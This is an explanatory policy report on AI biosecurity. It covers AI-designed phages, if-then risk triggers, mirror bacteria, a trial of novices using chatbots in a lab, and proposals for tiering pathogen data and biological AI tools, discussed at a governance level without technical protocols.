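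How much the AI contributed is also unclear. A review on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, praised the laboratory work but criticised the lack of explicit baselines. Without them, nobody can tell how many working phages a simpler method would have produced. However, King and colleagues confirmed that one of their phages uses a protein only distantly related to its usual counterpart, which suggests the AI did more than light editing. Brian Hie, the study's senior author, told Science News (*AI generated its first working genome*) that the team chose such a well-studied phage partly to see how novel the AI's changes were.

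The broad sentence in the summary stopped being true within six months, though the narrower conclusion about epidemic agents still stands. The committee described the tools of the time and wrote "currently", so it didn't strictly make a forecasting error. But people who set policy seldom read a report that carefully. Suppose a developer had read the summary in March 2025 and decided that viral genomes could stay in the training data because no tool could use them. A model trained that spring would have been permanently shaped by that decision, even though the reason for it would no longer have held by the autumn. Evo 2's developers had avoided this mistake with their broad exclusion.

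The committee had involved the right experts, including Hie himself, who wrote an appendix to its report. In *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design*, Hie (2025) says that models such as the first Evo can make progress at several levels of biological complexity. That was correct, but he gave no date, and he alone was responsible for the paper, which reviewed existing tools. If the committee had asked him and a few others for the probability of a working AI-designed phage within a year, readers would have had a much better idea of how long the finding was likely to last.

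The phage result also matters for deciding which viruses to leave in a model's training data. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing one viral family from the data mostly weakens a model on that family alone. If models can now design whole genomes for at least one group of phages, then leaving a family in may let a future model design that family's genomes as well as predict its proteins. As Crook pointed out, nobody yet knows whether the method would succeed as often with other groups of viruses. Still, the result strengthens the case for leaving doubtful families out of the training data for open-weight models.

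Governments have not settled how to regulate a virus that exists only as a design. In late July 2026 the National Institutes of Health announced a policy that bars experiments to make biological agents more harmful. The agency told The New York Times that the policy prohibits purely computational work only if it involves an "entity of concern". Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied that smallpox is easy to recognise as one, but that experts have no agreed way to judge the danger of a virus designed by an AI model.

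### If this happens, then look again

The National Academies committee seems to have expected its findings to go out of date, because it recommended a way to notice when they did. Under its "if-then" strategy, the government would decide in advance which developments to watch for and how to respond to each. The committee wanted measures of progress in data and capabilities, with thresholds that would trigger a risk assessment when a new development passed them.

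Some of the committee's examples are datasets. If scientists clearly link viral sequences to the severity of disease, the government should test whether AI models can predict or design that severity. If good data on viral family trees, combined with records of real outbreaks, becomes available, the government should look for new models of how viruses spread. Other examples are model capabilities. If a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", meaning one that can reproduce, the government should assess the risk of weapons development.

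The phages come close to meeting that last trigger. They are new viruses and they reproduce, but "predictably" is debatable, since 16 of 285 attempts succeeded (about one in 18) and the team had to test the designs in a laboratory to learn which ones worked. Missing a real change would be much worse than holding an unnecessary assessment, so it makes sense to hold one in borderline cases. The committee could have avoided the ambiguity by setting a numerical threshold, such as "if more than 1% of a model's designs work", which the phages would clearly have passed.

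An assessment under this strategy looks beyond what a model can do and uses four factors from an earlier National Academies report: how usable the technology is, how usable the product would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and what could be done to reduce the harm. Because of the fourth factor, assessors can downgrade a hazard when a treatment appears. An assessment of the phages would probably have ended quickly, because they don't infect people.

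The committee calls data a leading indicator because a biological model cannot learn what nobody has measured. Its main example is AlphaFold, a protein model that learned from about 200,000 structures, which laboratories had determined and deposited in a public database over several decades. Laboratory measurements take years to accumulate, and researchers usually have to apply for funding to make them. Outsiders can see a dataset growing well before anyone trains a model on it, which a company can do in a few months without telling anyone.

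A dataset's size alone is a poor indicator. During the pandemic, scientists deposited more than 15 million genomes of the COVID-19 virus in one database, but only a small fraction came with laboratory measurements of how that variant behaved, which a model would need to connect a sequence with its effects. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the report, stresses that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. This scarcity makes the indicator practical, because there are few datasets to watch.

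A trigger based on the amount of available data can give a very early and very imprecise warning. Protein structures accumulated for decades before AlphaFold, so a trigger set at the first few thousand would have gone off far too early. The committee admits that nobody knows how to estimate how much data a model needs. More data may not be enough either. Some of the best datasets linking viral sequences to behaviour cover the harmless viruses used in gene therapy, yet researchers who redesign those viruses with AI still need several rounds of laboratory testing.

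The phages also show how a data trigger can fail. Biologists had been publishing phage genomes for decades, and the advance came when models became good enough to learn from them, not from a new dataset of the kind the committee was watching for. A government that watched only for new datasets would have missed this, so governments also need triggers based on capabilities. These triggers give less notice, because by the time someone demonstrates a capability, the model already exists and may already be public.

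The if-then strategy is in some tension with the rest of the report, which urges US agencies to build large, public, well-organised biological datasets for AI. The same project could be both a research priority and a warning sign. This may be an advantage, because an agency that pays for a dataset knows about it years before publication and could carry out the assessment when it awards the grant.

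*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), another commentary, praises the strategy as a practical alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. That seems right, provided someone is responsible for watching for the triggers. The committee gave that job to the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, but the government renamed the institute and changed its mission three months after the report came out. A developer that adopts the strategy for its own filter would do well to make one named person responsible for each trigger.

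### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth mostly uses one of the two. Natural proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, which interest drug developers because the body's enzymes are slow to break them down.

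In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had given up her own work towards a mirror cell. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror infection. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect mirror ones, which could then spread without the usual checks.

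The group thought that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would take a large effort. They asked that nobody create them unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders not support research with that goal. They wanted a discussion about whether some of the steps towards a mirror cell need oversight, but did not ask for an end to research on mirror-image molecules.

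Seven years earlier, a horizon scan by Wintle and colleagues left out a fairly similar subject, xenobiology, the attempt to build life with unfamiliar chemistry. They gave it as an example of an issue that was too improbable, too difficult or too distant to include. They acknowledged that such issues can make good subjects for a scan for those same reasons, and suggested a separate process for them. The mirror bacteria group was in effect such a process. It concentrated on one remote hazard, which a workshop with 34 issues to discuss could not have done.

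Most later disagreement has been about where research should stop. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is still a distant prospect and that research on mirror-image molecules should continue. Other sceptics doubt that a mirror cell would do well in nature, since much of the available food would have the wrong handedness for it. The 38 scientists had considered this objection and thought such a cell could find enough nutrients that have no handedness.

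Scientists met to discuss the warning in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September. Few of them wanted to defend making a mirror bacterium, but they found it much harder to agree about molecular machinery that would help make mirror-image drugs and would also be a step towards a mirror cell. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. In January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* cited mirror life among the threats it considered when setting its Doomsday Clock, and said the international community had no plan to deal with it.

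### What a filter should do with the chemistry

Mirror bacteria are hard for a data filter to handle because the individual papers that lead towards them are harmless. These papers deal with making proteins, studying enzymes and designing drugs that last longer in the body. The danger would come from combining many such advances, some of which do not exist yet. If a filter scores one document at a time, there is no good reason for it to remove any of these papers, just as there was none for Swanson's fish oil papers.

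A keyword filter that removes documents containing "mirror bacteria" from training data would probably remove the warnings and keep the chemistry. The phrase appears mostly in articles that warn about the bacteria, and a chemist writing about a mirror-image enzyme may never use it. A model trained on the remaining documents could help with each step toward making mirror bacteria but could not explain why a biologist should hesitate before the last one.

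The Deep Ignorance filter's expert labels could not have reflected the warning because they come from WMDP, which appeared nine months before the *Science* article. The models came out eight months after the article, so there would have been time to add a few labels for the new subject.

Developers may not need to remove the chemistry relevant to mirror bacteria from today's training data, because the hazard is so distant. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model at the end of 2026 and people use it for four years before better models replace it. If mirror bacteria were at least a decade away in December 2024, nobody could build one before the end of 2034, four years after most people have stopped using the model. Anyone who wanted help by then would turn to a newer model, whose developer will have had several chances to update its hazard definition. Leaving the chemistry in today's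 training data therefore adds little risk, and removing it would make the model worse at a promising branch of drug research.

This argument depends on the forecast, and AI might speed up the work. If the estimate fell from ten years to three, the first mirror cell would be expected while a model released that day was still in use. The developer therefore needs a trigger, such as a published advance that leads a few named outside experts to estimate that the first mirror cell is less than five years away. Five years leaves time for the developer to train a new model and for people to stop using the old one.

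Detailed plans for assembling the separate advances into a living cell deserve different treatment even now. They have almost no use except to build such a cell, so excluding them would hinder drug research very little. A hosted model's classifier can also start blocking requests for help with these plans today, since hardly any legitimate user needs them.

### Novices with chatbots in a laboratory

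Forecasts about what AI will let people do need checking just as much. High scores by language models on written tests led many researchers and policy specialists to worry that novices could soon do work that used to require training. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that such tests do not show whether a beginner can get good advice from a chatbot during a long and confusing task.

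They ran the trial of novices that *BioTIER* describes, which randomly assigned 153 people to work with either language models from mid-2025 or internet access alone. They registered their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group, which makes it hard to pick a favorite comparison afterwards. Independent judges assessed the results.

The main measure was how many people completed a core series of tasks. Four of the 77 people in the group with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the group without (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates nearly equal, so the result gives no reason to think that the models made people worse at the tasks.

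The trial also cannot rule out that the models helped substantially. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model and twice as many, 13.2%, succeed with one, a trial of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 28% of the time. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true success rate with a model would have to be about 22%, more than three times the rate without one. SecureBio's researchers later noted that too few people in either group finished.

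The separate tasks provide more information because more people succeeded at them. The group with language models did better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes a modest hindrance, no effect and a large benefit.

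The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) is more alarming. It reports that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier AI model. The two findings can both be true, because language models are good at writing plans, but a beginner with a good plan can still have cells die for no obvious reason. The National Academies' committee likewise thought that AI-enabled biological tools did little to make physical production easier, though it expected that automated laboratories might eventually do so.

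The laboratory trial is a reason not to expand a filter's hazard definition every time a model scores higher on a written test, but it is a much weaker reason to remove anything from the definition. A developer who decided in 2026 that troubleshooting advice was harmless because novices had gained nothing from it would be relying on a small trial of models that companies had already replaced. The developer should at least record which models the evidence came from, so the next reviewer can see how old it is.

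Trials like this one will always be somewhat out of date because participants need weeks in a laboratory and researchers need months to analyse the results. Hong and colleagues published theirs about half a year after the work ended. A developer could get earlier results by testing each new model before release on one or two of the easier tasks, where roughly half of the beginners succeed unaided. A trial with the same number of people could then detect a much smaller effect, and comparing results across successive models would show whether they were giving beginners more help.

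## Biosecurity Data Levels: a proposal for classifying new data

The National Academies committee wanted the government to watch for new datasets that could make biological models more dangerous. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would go further and restrict a small share of new data before AI developers can get it. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, according to what a model could learn from it. They took the names from laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are unrelated, so level 4 data need not come from a level 4 laboratory. The paper and a shorter version in *Science* appeared in the same week of February 2026.

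Bloomfield and colleagues write that researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that these researchers, more than 100 of them, had endorsed the framework itself, but Bloomfield and colleagues don't claim that they endorsed its five levels.

### What each level covers

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
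|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registered users, whose downloads the host logs and limits |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics change hosts or escape detection | Users who have proved their identity |
| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose, in a secure environment |
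| 4 | What makes some variants from pandemic-capable families worse than the known natural ones | Users who pass screening in advance, in the most closely monitored environment |

Level 1 covers roughly what Evo 2's developers left out of their training data. The higher levels mainly cover functional data, meaning laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to its behaviour.

Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, explained the choice in *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Academics freely share and modify each other's models, and the group doubted that anyone could control this. Functional data is easier to control because producing it is expensive and requires a laboratory and expertise.

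Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0, though nobody has counted. The guess looks reasonable for proteins, since virus families that infect eukaryotes made up 0.26% of the collection that Maiwald and colleagues filtered.

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they send their code to the data and only results that pass a check can leave. Pannu's example is OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse the clinical records of 95% of the British population without seeing them. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such systems are not yet proven for large AI training runs. The environment would also have to stop users from taking out a model trained on the most hazardous data, because publishing the model would defeat the purpose of restricting the data.

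The levels rely on a phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues themselves consider vague. Each level above 0 applies to data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn certain things, and they criticise US rules on dual-use research for making scientists apply the same phrase. They propose that experts turn the levels into detailed rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists would find such rules easier to follow, but the rules would go out of date as official lists do. The list of virus families under level 3 could be wrong within a year, even though the level's broad description could stay correct for decades.

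### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules and revisit them regularly. They don't want the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to run the system permanently, because an agency that pays for research may not be objective about its risks. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, whom most US research oversight doesn't cover.

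A scientist would classify a planned dataset before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the more worrying types of experiment itself or delegate the review to some of its members. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and appeals are meant to avoid problems with how NIH handles requests for human genetic data. Its committees can take months, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible.

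Bloomfield and colleagues do not say how long the committees should have to decide. The United States Government (2026) gave 90 days where practicable, and 30 days for urgent cases, to the panel that will review risky biology projects. Assigning a dataset to a level should be simpler than assessing a whole project, so 30 days seems enough for ordinary cases. There should also be a consequence if a committee misses the deadline. The scientist could start work under their own classification but hold back the data until the committee decides.

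Classifying data before it is collected has a big advantage over a pretraining filter, which can only remove documents already in circulation. But projects take years, so a committee might put a dataset at level 0 in 2027 that it would put at level 3 in 2030, when the data is ready to publish. Under the US policy of July 2026, scientists must keep reassessing their funded projects and stop if the risk becomes too high. The Board should at least require a second classification just before release, since nobody can undo a release.

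### How often the Board should review its rules

Bloomfield and colleagues set no interval for reviews. The July policy must have one at least every four years, which would be too slow for data. The average discovery would wait 24 months for a review, and laboratories could go on publishing the newly hazardous type of data in the meantime. Suppose they publish six such datasets a year, an illustrative figure:

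| How the Board changes the rules | Average wait | Datasets published during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Review every four years | 24 months | 12 |
| Review every year | 6 months | 3 |
| Interim rule one month after the discovery | 1 month | 0.5 |

A yearly review seems about right for the full set of rules, because scientists need some stability to plan their work and the Board needs time to commission experiments on which data matters most. The workload would not be unusual, as the July policy has officials update a list of foreign countries, institutions and people of concern at least once a year. But one good dataset may be enough to train a model, so a yearly review alone leaves too long a gap. Between reviews, the Board should be able to move a type of data up a level immediately and take comments afterwards, as HHS did with hybrid coronaviruses.

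The Board can later loosen a restriction that is too broad, but it can't fix one that was too narrow, because released data, like open model weights, can't be recalled. That favors making restrictions easy to increase, but doing so could leave harmless data restricted for years, as happened with *Brucella* on the select agent list. The Board could guard against this by publishing a decision each year on every restricted type of data, with its reasons for any restriction it keeps.

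### If sequences alone are enough

In basing the levels on functional data, Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly assume that such data is especially useful for learning dangerous abilities, because cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to predict a virus's behaviour easily from its genome alone. They write that the framework "would require revision" if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of sequence data.

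Some evidence already supported this when they published. They cite the AI-designed phages, which came from a model trained on sequences. They also cite a working paper by some of the same researchers, in which extra training on viral sequences made a genome model better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Unannotated sequences belong to level 1, but immune escape is one of the abilities that level 3 is meant to restrict.

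The protein-model experiment of October 2026 gives mixed evidence on the proposal. The largest model learned something about the effects of viral mutations from sequences alone, but each family's data mattered mostly for that family, which supports the general idea of controlling data. Maiwald worked on both the experiment and the data levels, so the experiment is not an independent test of them.

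The presenter of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) called the phages a powerful warning sign. Pannu worries that, because AI methods are general, a model that could easily design phages might be easy to repurpose for human viruses. But writing a genome that works is different from predicting how the resulting virus will behave. The phages make level 1 data look less harmless than its place in the scheme suggests, though they don't show that models no longer need functional data.

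The Board would need a clearer test than "generalise well enough", and it could run one on harmless viruses. Researchers could train one model on phage sequences alone and another on the same sequences plus laboratory measurements, then compare how well the two predict the behaviour of phages that were in neither training set. If the gap in accuracy fell below an agreed size, the Board would have to revise the levels. Repeating the test every year would give some warning by showing whether the gap was closing.

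The obvious revision, moving viral sequences from level 1 to level 3, would be difficult because scientists have already published millions of them.

### Data that is already public

The proposal covers only newly created data. As Axios put it, nobody can recall high-risk biological data once it is on the open web. Copies remain on laboratory computers and in other databases, and developers may already have trained models on them. A law against possessing data that anyone could download last year would also be hard to enforce or reconcile with free expression, which Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to respect.

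A rule for new data leaves out any dangerous data that already exists. If the National Academies committee was right in 2025 that suitable data was lacking, the rule would miss little, because most of the data worth controlling did not exist yet. The phages cast doubt on this for viruses of bacteria, but the scarcity of functional data is still a reason to start with new measurements.

The rule will miss more as time passes, because some data will turn out to be hazardous after the Board has let it through. Suppose a laboratory releases a dataset on an animal virus in 2028, and in 2031 doctors find the virus in people. What the Board can do then depends on the original level:

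| Level at release | Who has the data in 2031 | What the Board can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anyone, with no record | Restrict similar data in future |
| 1 or 2 | Registered users who downloaded it | Stop further downloads and contact those users |
| 3 or 4 | Nobody outside the secure environment | Tighten access the same day |

One argument for putting data of uncertain risk at level 1 instead of level 0 is that registration is a small burden and leaves a record of who has the data if scientists later change their minds about the risk. Users might ignore a request to delete their copies, but most would be researchers with a reputation to protect.

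Weaker measures could still help a little with data that is already open. A database could require registration for an old dataset, which would prevent casual downloads and might keep the data out of some training collections. Pannu thinks that even minor barriers to sensitive data make a difference. But restricting a dataset draws attention to it, and someone with a copy can post it again. The Board could instead tell AI developers in confidence which old datasets to leave out of their next training runs. If developers cooperate, this kind of pretraining filter suits old data better than the levels do.

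The Board would also have to decide what counts as new. A scientist might compile measurements from hundreds of old papers into one consistent table. Every number in it would already be public, but a model could learn much more easily from the table than from the papers. Such a compilation should probably count as new data, for the same reason that a filter should not assess Swanson's papers only one at a time.

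### Would the levels have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that policymakers remove restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. Turner, an academic at the University of Virginia, admires the framework but asks whether this exception would have worked in early 2020. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), he suggests that many early studies of how mutations affected the virus would have fallen under level 3 or even level 4. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the virus was, and perhaps before the panel had met.

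The genome itself would have been at level 1, so a vaccine designer would have needed only an account to get it. Pannu also says that designing the vaccines on a computer was quick, and that trials, approval and distribution took much longer. But she credits earlier research on the original SARS virus with showing scientists which protein to target. If the data levels had been in place when that research was done, some of it would probably have been restricted, and an exception for the new virus alone would not have released it. An outbreak rule therefore also has to cover data on the virus's close relatives.

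Turner is right that the exception can't wait for a committee. A 30-day urgent review started on the day the genome came out would have ended on 9 February 2020, and an ordinary 90-day review would have ended on 9 April, well after the pandemic declaration. Health workers can act much faster. Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026) describes how Uganda detected an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola, in six days and notified authorities in less than one. The restrictions could lift automatically on such a notification and return after 60 days unless the Board extended the exception.

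An automatic rule would sometimes lift restrictions for an outbreak that soon died out, and any data posted openly in those weeks would stay open. The Board could limit the damage by dropping the approvals and the waiting but still requiring accounts, so that any identifiable scientist could use level 3 data the same day. In a pandemic as large as COVID-19, the case for full release would be much stronger, because researchers everywhere would need the data and many would be new to the field.

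### The burden on scientists

Pannu expects levels 3 and 4 to affect a few dozen laboratories at most, and thinks they probably limit access to their data already. This is an informed guess, since nobody tracks such datasets and privately funded research is especially hard to see.

Level 1 would affect far more people, including plant scientists who study crop viruses. All of them would need accounts, and limits on bulk downloads could obstruct anyone training a model. Influenza researchers already face similar requirements. GISAID, a database of pathogen genomes, requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms, as Carter and Butchello (2026) note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Their interviewees warned that checks on affiliation can favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The data levels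 would have the same problem.

Secure environments would cost much more, because they need enough computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform for small laboratories, with user fees to help keep it running. Without that money, the rules would make research in this field too expensive for small groups.

Scientists might also benefit. Virologists would have well-organised data in one place, and developers could publish their models with less worry about someone retraining them to cause harm. EBRC (2026) has separately proposed a managed system for biological data, in which a single user agreement would replace today's incompatible requirements. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, object to policies that concentrate on reducing risk, and want governments to invest in the benefits too. A publicly funded platform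 would partly meet that objection, but restrictions alone would not.

### Different rules in different countries

If the United States puts a type of data at level 3 and another country leaves it at level 0, a scientist in the second country can post it publicly. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that in the long run their framework will work only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

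Pannu is hopeful because a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state, which would struggle to vaccinate its own population secretly. She thinks China has as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic. American rules could achieve a good deal on their own at first, since most of the high-level data comes from the United States, according to the description of *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a 2026 interview with Pannu and Bloomfield. They would achieve less as laboratories elsewhere produced more of this data.

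Even matching rules would not stop everyone. RAND researchers warn that states and other well-resourced groups may be immune to access controls, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. Pannu is mainly concerned with lone actors and small groups, who can't easily run their own experiments to replace the data they are denied.

### NTI's alternative: grading tools

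Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for NTI, which published it in January 2026. They interviewed developers, funders and other experts and held a workshop on a draft. Their framework grades biological AI tools by how much they could help someone cause harm, and sets stricter conditions for people who want the whole model than for those who use it through an API, a connection to the developer's server:

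| Risk of the tool | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3: medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

In the lightest check, a developer confirms a person's email address and affiliation. In the strictest, the developer also verifies the person's identity, looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, and checks documents such as a grant.

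Carter and Butchello expect developers and biosecurity experts to update the guidance as technology changes, but they propose no board and no timetable. They put a general model trained on varied protein or genome sequences at level 2 if nobody has validated it with experiments, but say that a model may deserve a higher grade once experiments confirm that its novel designs work. Another team's laboratory results could therefore raise a tool's grade without any change to the tool, and only a developer who still hosted it could then tighten access.

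In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner calls the two frameworks complementary, and tool grading covers the main gaps in the data levels. It applies to a new tool even if the developer trained it on old public data, and it would still work if sequences alone were enough.

Persuading developers to manage access to their tools is difficult. Turner, who sits on promotion committees, says they reward scientists for publishing code and parameters openly, while most would give little credit for a managed release. Someone also has to maintain the server for years. Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide free or cheap hosting, which would help with the cost but not with promotion. Funders could do more by making managed access a condition of grants for the riskiest tools, so that scientists who complied would not be at a disadvantage to those who didn't.

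### Whether anyone has adopted them

No government or funder appears to have adopted either framework. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes the data levels as a proposal. The US policy of July 2026 has no data levels, though it requires the White House science office to convene officials to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Some companies restrict their tools much as NTI's framework proposes, but they began before NTI published it. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use its protein model AlphaFold 3 through a server but gives the parameters only to academic and other non-commercial users.

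NIH could act before Congress does. Bloomfield and colleagues would prefer a law that covers everyone, but they note that NIH pioneered rules on human research subjects and helped write early guidelines on genetic engineering. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the agency is implementing the July policy, and federal agencies have until 16 January 2027 to issue their guidance. Scientists whose projects go to the new review panel must already submit a risk-reduction plan, which can include how they will share information. NIH could ask them to propose a data level in the same plan. That would test the levels on a small number of real projects, but it would not reach the private laboratories that the government knows least about.
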